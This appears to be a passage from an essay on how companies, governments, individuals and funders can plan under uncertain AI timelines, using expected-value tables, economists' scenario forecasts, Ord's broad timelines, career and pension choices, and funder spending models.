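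Suppose a security program costs $100 million and takes a year to build. If AI research is about to accelerate, a company that starts the program now prevents a $1 billion loss, while one that waits for measurements prevents only $600 million of it. If research doesn't accelerate, the program is useless. The table shows the average gain from each approach.

| Chance of acceleration | Start now | Wait for measurements |
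|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | $50 million |
| 20% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $250 million |

At 50%, the company should start now. Waiting would be better only if late protection still prevented more than 90% of the loss. If the response cost $600 million instead, perhaps because it meant halting some research, starting now would lose $100 million on average at 50%, and waiting would break even. The company should then start early only if the chance of acceleration were above 60%. Companies should therefore start cheap measures, such as keeping logs, on the basis of a forecast, and require a higher probability before taking expensive ones. This changes if the harm would be complete before anyone could measure the cause, because late protection would then be worthless.

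Expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the evidence that METR could not publish, and the company has not disclosed how much acceleration it expects, or when. A company may also slant its forecasts, predicting slow progress to avoid an expensive obligation or fast progress to impress investors. Showing the full forecasts to an independent evaluator before each decision would reduce this problem without revealing them to competitors.

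### Economists' forecasts under three scenarios

Governments have to plan for AI's economic effects as well as its capabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by describing three levels of AI capability in 2030 and reporting economic forecasts under each. The forecasts came from academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public.

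| Scenario for 2030 | Software | Research | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Runs laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells | Wash dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | Outperforms all freelance software engineers | Does years of research in months or days | Help in any home or factory |

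On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress and 38.6% to slow progress. The slow scenario already looks modest in software. By March 2026, one model had a 50% chance of completing METR tasks that take people about 12 hours, though these tasks are tidier than most freelance work.

The economists expected better AI but not a very different economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and the history of earlier technologies.

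If progress is rapid, they expect growth of 3.5% a year. Over twenty years, that would make the economy 21% larger than growth of 2.5% would. In the same scenario, they expect that by 2050 the share of adults working or looking for work will fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households will own 80% of all wealth. The expert groups attribute about half of the fall in participation to AI, equivalent to some 10 million lost jobs.

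The overall forecast is therefore an average across possible futures. An economist who expects 2.5% overall and 3.5% after rapid progress, and who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, must expect an average of 2.25% otherwise. A finance ministry that budgets for 2.5% is probably using a figure that nobody expects either with or without rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues asked people to predict the effects of six policies twice, once based on their overall expectations and once assuming rapid progress. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a guaranteed job. The public supported both the targeted and the broad measures. Karger and colleagues cite research suggesting that retraining suits slow, uneven adoption, while rapid automation may require larger changes in taxes and redistribution than any made in peacetime. The economists'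 preference for retraining fits their overall forecast that the economy will stay close to its usual path, so it is weaker guidance for a government that thinks rapid progress is likely.

The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Their forecasts varied much more under the rapid scenario. A labour ministry that used only AI capability as its trigger for acting would therefore not know what action to take, because economists would still disagree about the effect on jobs. The ministry should also watch employment and wages.

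### A scenario exercise for thirty governments

World leaders requested the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit in Britain. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe what AI might be able to do by 2030. More than 100 experts contributed, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and outside specialists, companies and civil society groups reviewed drafts.

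The writers drew on research by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute. They started from current trends and considered what might change them. Progress could slow or level off if developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at its present rate, supported by hundreds of billions of dollars invested in data centres. Or it could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. In their summary, they call all of these paths plausible and give no probabilities.

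The exercise did not lead directly to a decision. The writers make no policy recommendations, so each government has to draw its own conclusions. They do describe an "evidence dilemma" that governments face. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The problem of expected and observed capability arises here too, but laws are harder to withdraw than a company's security program.

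Leaving out probabilities made it easier for so many countries to support one document, since none had to accept another's odds. It also left them without a way to decide how much to spend on preparing for each path. The scenarios were still useful for recognising signs of each path. Nine months later, METR found evidence at one company for the mechanism behind the fastest path, and a government that had prepared for that path would have known which plan to use.

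### Whether scenarios need probabilities

A planner who divides a limited budget can't avoid weighting the scenarios, just as she can't avoid guessing at a single probability. If nobody writes the weights down, readers may treat three scenarios as equally likely, or plan for the middle one because it feels moderate.

Planners do not need exact probabilities. Suppose a labour ministry can either expand retraining or build a system for paying income support to millions of people. Retraining is worth $3 billion if progress is slow or moderate and $1 billion if it is rapid. The payment system is worth $1 billion if progress is slow or moderate and $9 billion if it is rapid. The payment system is the better choice if the chance of rapid progress is above 20%. Officials who put that chance at 30% and 60% can therefore agree to build the payment system, but only if they state their estimates.

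Using probabilities can lead planners to drop a scenario that is unlikely but very damaging. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning only for comfortable futures that seem probable, and argue that preparing for harder ones often produces tools that also work in easier ones. They also point out that a government that knows an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know from that number whether its own actions would change it. Forecasters can give the probability under each policy, for example with and without new export controls, but few do.

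A scenario's probability is also easy to misread. The rapid scenario covers five areas: research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics. If AI had an independent 70% chance of reaching the described level in each, it would have only a 17% chance of reaching it in all five. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking which scenario would fit best on balance. Their 61.4% is therefore the chance that the moderate or rapid description will be the closest match, not the chance that everything in either description will come true.

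Rough probabilities are better than none when choosing between competing uses of the same money. A government should have at least a basic plan for any disaster it could not recover from, even if the probability is low, and use the probability only to decide how much to spend beyond that.

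## How individuals and funders plan

Most people have one career and one set of savings, so they are less able than a government to prepare for several futures at once. *Broad Timelines*, which the philosopher Toby Ord wrote for Forethought in March 2026, considers how people should plan when informed forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades.

### Ord's case for a wide range of dates

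Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines it as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median date is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so he sees a 10% chance of arrival by about 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2126.

He thinks the experts' lasting disagreement makes a narrow range of dates unreasonable. Someone who is confident of 2028 has to assume that nearly all the informed people who expect a later date are wrong. But when equally informed people disagree, the other side has the better judgment about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody can properly judge all their evidence. Many of them give wide ranges themselves.

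Disagreement between forecasters can widen a planner's range of dates. Suppose a planner trusts two forecasters equally, and one has an 80% interval of 2028 to 2035 while the other has 2036 to 2070. Averaging the two forecasts gives the planner an 80% interval from roughly the first forecaster's 20th percentile to the second's 80th, perhaps 2029 to 2060. That is far wider than the first forecaster's interval and starts seven years earlier than the second's.

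The argument works best for someone who can't judge the evidence herself. A specialist who knows of evidence others have overlooked can reasonably hold a narrower range. Ord's figures predate METR's November findings. After those findings, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before the end of 2027. Anyone who uses Ord's range today should probably give the next few years more weight than he did.

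Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against transformative AI arriving early by giving that possibility more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety do this, and may even be betting on an early date. If transformative AI takes until 2035, the world will have different political leaders and perhaps different leading AI companies, so plans that depend on the current ones will lose much of their value. He also suggests that people who take late dates seriously spend less time following daily AI news.

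### A book that takes five years

Ord gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long a book takes to have much effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it, then wait for publication and another year or more for people to read it and act on it. Another book about the risks, which Ord once thought it was too late to write, therefore keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have if AI timelines didn't matter.

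That figure applies only if all the benefit comes at the five-year mark. If the benefit were spread evenly over the following ten years, the book would keep only about 60% of its value under Ord's forecast, because the chance that AI has arrived keeps growing. A reader who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years would cut the book's value by at least half.

The book may still be the best choice even if it loses half its value, since a person's best option may be several times better than the next best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He cites Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He and William MacAskill founded it in 2009, and it now has more than 10,000 members. His earlier book, *The Precipice*, also had time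 to influence people, although he had worried that AGI might come first. Because Ord chose these successes himself, they show that slow projects can succeed but are weak evidence of how often they do.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research agreed in a comment on the essay that forecasts should be wide but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

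He also thinks that work aimed at an early date does more good for the same effort, provided AI does arrive then. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. The world will have changed less, so it is easier to design something that fits it. Early arrival is also more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove. People also think more practically about events that are close. Finally, he expects work aimed at an early date to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at a late date would be if AI came early.

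Ord agrees that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but still wants a balanced portfolio, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him.

Other commenters questioned the leverage. One argued that researchers are less likely to have learned how to control AI the sooner it arrives, which makes control research less attractive and efforts to delay AI more attractive. Another doubted that focusing on early arrival does little harm if AI comes late, because AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing ahead.

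### Weighting the scenarios

A planner can combine probability and leverage by multiplying them. Suppose early, middle and late arrival have chances of 30%, 35% and 35%, and leverage of 3, 1 and 1. The products are 0.9, 0.35 and 0.35, which add to 1.6. Early arrival gets 0.9/1.6, or 56% of the weight, although it has only a 30% chance.

The figure of 3 is only an illustration, because Greenblatt's comment gives no number. The table shows how much depends on it by comparing two projects. The quick project produces 1 unit of useful work no matter when AI arrives. The slow one produces nothing if AI arrives early and 2 units otherwise. Each project's total is its output in each case multiplied by that case's probability and leverage, then added together.

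| Leverage of early arrival | Weight on early arrival | Value of the quick project | Value of the slow project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 46% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 56% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 68% | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The quick project is better only if the leverage is above about 2.3. Two people who agree on every probability can choose different projects because one guesses a leverage of 2 and the other guesses 3. The threshold also depends on Greenblatt's claim about late arrival. It would rise to 3.5 if the quick project were only half as useful when AI comes later.

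Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates part of this figure. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, so the benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. Two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated that value by multiplying together the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in charge, and avoiding later mistakes about values or failures to cooperate.

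Mia's estimate of how likely the future is to go very well was 0.27 for 2035 (0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55) and 0.21 for 2027. Will's estimates were 0.068 and 0.044. Although they differed by about a factor of four, both thought preventing a takeover would be worth more in 2035, by 29% for Mia and 54% for Will. If someone can reduce the risk of takeover three times as much in the early scenario, their leverage there is therefore about 2.3 times as high by Mia's figures and 1.9 times by Will's. In the example, the two projects would be equally good by Mia's figures, and the slow one would be better by Will's.

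Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have the most leverage if AI comes early. Funders probably have more leverage if it comes around 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. People who want to improve the future in other ways should tentatively focus on later dates. The two researchers warn that they might have found the early future more valuable if they had made their estimates on a different day. Anyone who uses a leverage figure should therefore check whether doubling or halving it would change their choice.

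### A doctorate, a career change and a pension

These choices differ in what they pay in each outcome and in how easily a person can undo them.

| Choice | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year doctorate | Little benefit beyond what she learns and publishes on the way | Decades of benefit | She can leave, but loses time and pay |
| Career change | Useful if the new job has quick results | Useful if her skills keep their value | Often possible, at some cost |
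| Retirement saving | Useless, or vital if she loses her job | Essential | She can spend savings later, but can't recover the years of growth she missed |

Suppose a student is choosing between a doctorate that is valuable only if AI takes more than five years to arrive and a job that is worth the same either way. If p is the chance that AI arrives within five years, the doctorate has to be worth more than 1 / (1 − p) times as much as the job in the case where AI arrives later. That is 1.25 times at Ord's 20% and twice at Greenblatt's 50%. The doctorate may be worth more than twice as much to someone with a rare talent for research, but a student who was nearly indifferent before considering AI is better off taking the job. A student can use the first year of a doctorate to test whether research suits her, since she loses much less than five years if she leaves then. She has reason to be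 wary of a thesis that depends on the details of today's AI models.

Someone considering a career change should look at how long the new work would take to have an effect. Forethought's note says that helping candidates for junior political office is worth more if AI comes in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates need time to reach higher office. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if it comes by 2027. A temporary contract or a leave of absence lets someone try the new work before giving up the old job.

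Saving for retirement can still make sense for someone who sees a 50% chance that AI will make everyone rich or end civilisation before she retires. Suppose a 35-year-old saves $10,000 and earns 4% a year above inflation. By 65 she has about $32,000. If there is a 50% chance that the money will be useless by then, the expected amount is about $16,000. Saving increases what she can expect to spend as long as the chance that the money will still be useful is above 31%. This calculation values a dollar at 65 the same as a dollar at 35, but a person who reaches 65 with no savings needs it far more. AI might also take her job without making her rich, and she could then need the money well before 65, so it makes sense to keep some of it in an account that she can draw on early.

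A person who doesn't save because she expects the breakthrough to arrive early may be poor for decades if the forecast is wrong, whereas saving when the forecast is right means she has missed some holidays. Debt carries a similar danger, because a student who borrows for a degree has to repay the loan whatever happens to the jobs the degree was meant to lead to.

### Students leaving computer science

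Many American students seem to have changed their plans already. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Final figures are due in January. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), the number of students in four-year computer science programmes had risen from about 149,000 in 2018 to 233,000 in 2024, then dropped to 206,000 in 2025. A 12.4% fall from the 2025 figure would leave about 181,000, still a fifth more than in 2018.

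AI probably explains a good part of this among undergraduates. Total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly in 2026, and health majors at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%, so students are choosing other subjects rather than avoiding college. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs analysis that found the first statistically significant sign of students changing majors in response to AI, with no such pattern before the 2024–25 academic year. Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, told MarketWatch (2026) that one cause was the belief that AI will write more of the code.

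He also cited large layoffs at technology companies, though it is hard to tell how many of those jobs AI replaced. Computer science enrolment also fell after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, but it later recovered. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that the economist Jacob Light found the latest decline in a set of more than 50 million course sections. He regards it as a warning sign, not proof that AI is responsible.

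Among graduate students, causes other than AI matter more. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that total master's enrolment in computer science fell by roughly 26% in 2025, while new enrolment fell by only 10.3%. The association attributes the difference partly to large earlier classes graduating and to visa problems. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also cites affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans. Nobody has yet measured how much of the decline is due to AI.

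A student who starts a degree in 2026 will look for work in about 2030, so today's job market is a poor guide. Damia Sargent, whom MarketWatch interviewed, enrolled at a computing college near the height of the boom. She graduated in 2026 with $96,000 of debt and works as a cashier while looking for a job as a web developer. Students who now avoid the subject could make the opposite mistake. The head of her college thinks falling enrolment could eventually cause a shortage of graduates. He has an interest in attracting students, but his reasoning is sound if demand for programmers recovers. A student who can delay the choice has good reason to. At Carleton College in Minnesota, for example, students don't have to declare a major until the end of their second year.

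### Which work to do first

People who want to reduce the risks from AI also have to decide what to do first. Ord considered this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in 2014, when surveys of experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050. He thought research on a specific risk done 25 to 35 years ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it might address the wrong problem or duplicate work that someone else would have done anyway.

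Other work is worth more if people do it early. A person who gets a degree at the start of her career has more years to use it. An organisation heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it finds out soon. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in stages, so the first stage can't wait until the last few years. Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades, first to building a movement and choosing its direction, then to gathering money and influence, and then to specialist technical work.

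When to switch to technical work depends on how much time remains. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by 1.3 to 2 in three years and by 3 to 15 in twelve. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2029 therefore has much less reason to recruit than someone who accepts Ord's median of 2038. Ord allowed for some technical research early on, because it can show whether a risk is real and can attract other researchers.

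### How fast a funder should spend

Funders face the same problem with money. It can earn a return if they wait to spend it, but it may then arrive too late to help. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety, starting with about $4 billion.

Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and saves the rest. Savings grow by 20% a year at first, partly because new donors arrive, and later by 8.5%. Spending has diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much progress. Influence fades, losing half its value in about three years. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and an S-shaped curve turns preparedness into a chance that AGI goes well. The program then looks for the spending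 plan that makes this total as large as possible:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. The table shows roughly how much of its capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The three levels of difficulty correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

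| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

At the time, funders were spending at most 3% a year. The expected date of AGI matters most when the problem is hard. A funder that expects AGI soon has to spend heavily to have any chance, while one that expects it decades from now should save until it can afford enough to make a difference. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best plan beat constant spending of 4% a year by 39% when the median date for AGI was 2030, but by only 15% for 2040 and 12% for 2050.

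The results are less precise than they look, because the model has about 40 inputs and Cook wrote that he had sometimes spent no more than five minutes on one. The model also leaves out research that other people would pay for, which the two consider its biggest weakness. More than half of the wealth they used to estimate the starting money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. When Cook later treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain, the best constant spending rate fell to between 4% and 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. That is much slower than most of the rates in the table, but still faster than funders were spending.

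A funder doesn't need a very accurate date for the breakthrough. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) combined a forecast with a median of 2027 and another with a median of 2039. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in either one made almost no difference to the result. But a funder who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast could gain roughly 20% to 40% by switching to the right one and adjusting its spending. Small forecast errors matter little because a funder can spend slightly more or slightly less. The solar manufacturer had to either build or not build, so more information was most valuable to it near the breakeven probability.

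The model also assigns no value to money left over after AGI arrives. In a separate comment, Cook guesses that such money will probably be useless after superintelligence, and thinks donors should therefore give faster. That advice suits a foundation better than a household. If the guess is wrong, the foundation has only helped people sooner than it needed to, while a household that spent its savings may have nothing to live on.

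### One career and a whole community

One person will usually do better to choose a single project and do it well than to spend 56% of her time on early arrival because it has a 56% weight. A community can divide its members between scenarios, and the best division depends on how quickly the benefit of adding people shrinks.

Suppose 100 people work on AI safety, and each doubling of the number working on a scenario adds the same benefit before weighting by probability and leverage. The best division matches the weights, with 56 people preparing for early arrival and 22 each for middle and late arrival. One more person adds about the scenario's weight divided by the number already working on it. If 80 people are preparing for early arrival and 10 for each of the others, a newcomer adds about 0.9/80, or 0.011, by joining the 80, and 0.35/10, or 0.035, by joining either smaller group. She should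 prepare for a later date even if she agrees that early arrival deserves the most weight. If only 30 people were preparing for early arrival and 35 for each of the others, she would add three times as much by joining the 30. The leverage figure must leave out neglectedness, because dividing by the number of people already accounts for it.

A newcomer therefore needs to know what other people are doing, but both sides lack evidence about this. Ord thinks AI safety workers may already lean too far towards early dates, but admits that the whole portfolio is hard to see. One commenter disagrees, and says that people researching problems other than controlling AI almost never consider how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. A count of projects by the date at which they would become useful would help funders more than another round of forecasts. A newcomer's own abilities also matter, since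 someone who is four times as good at a slow project as at a quick one adds more by choosing the slow one, even if the quick one is three times as valuable per unit of work.

A community can take risks that its members can't. If 56 of its 100 members prepare for the breakthrough to come early and it doesn't, the other 44 have still done useful work, but each of the 56 still has to earn a living for decades. Someone who takes a job preparing for an early breakthrough should keep paying into a pension, and a funder who wants people to take these jobs should pay them enough to afford the contributions.
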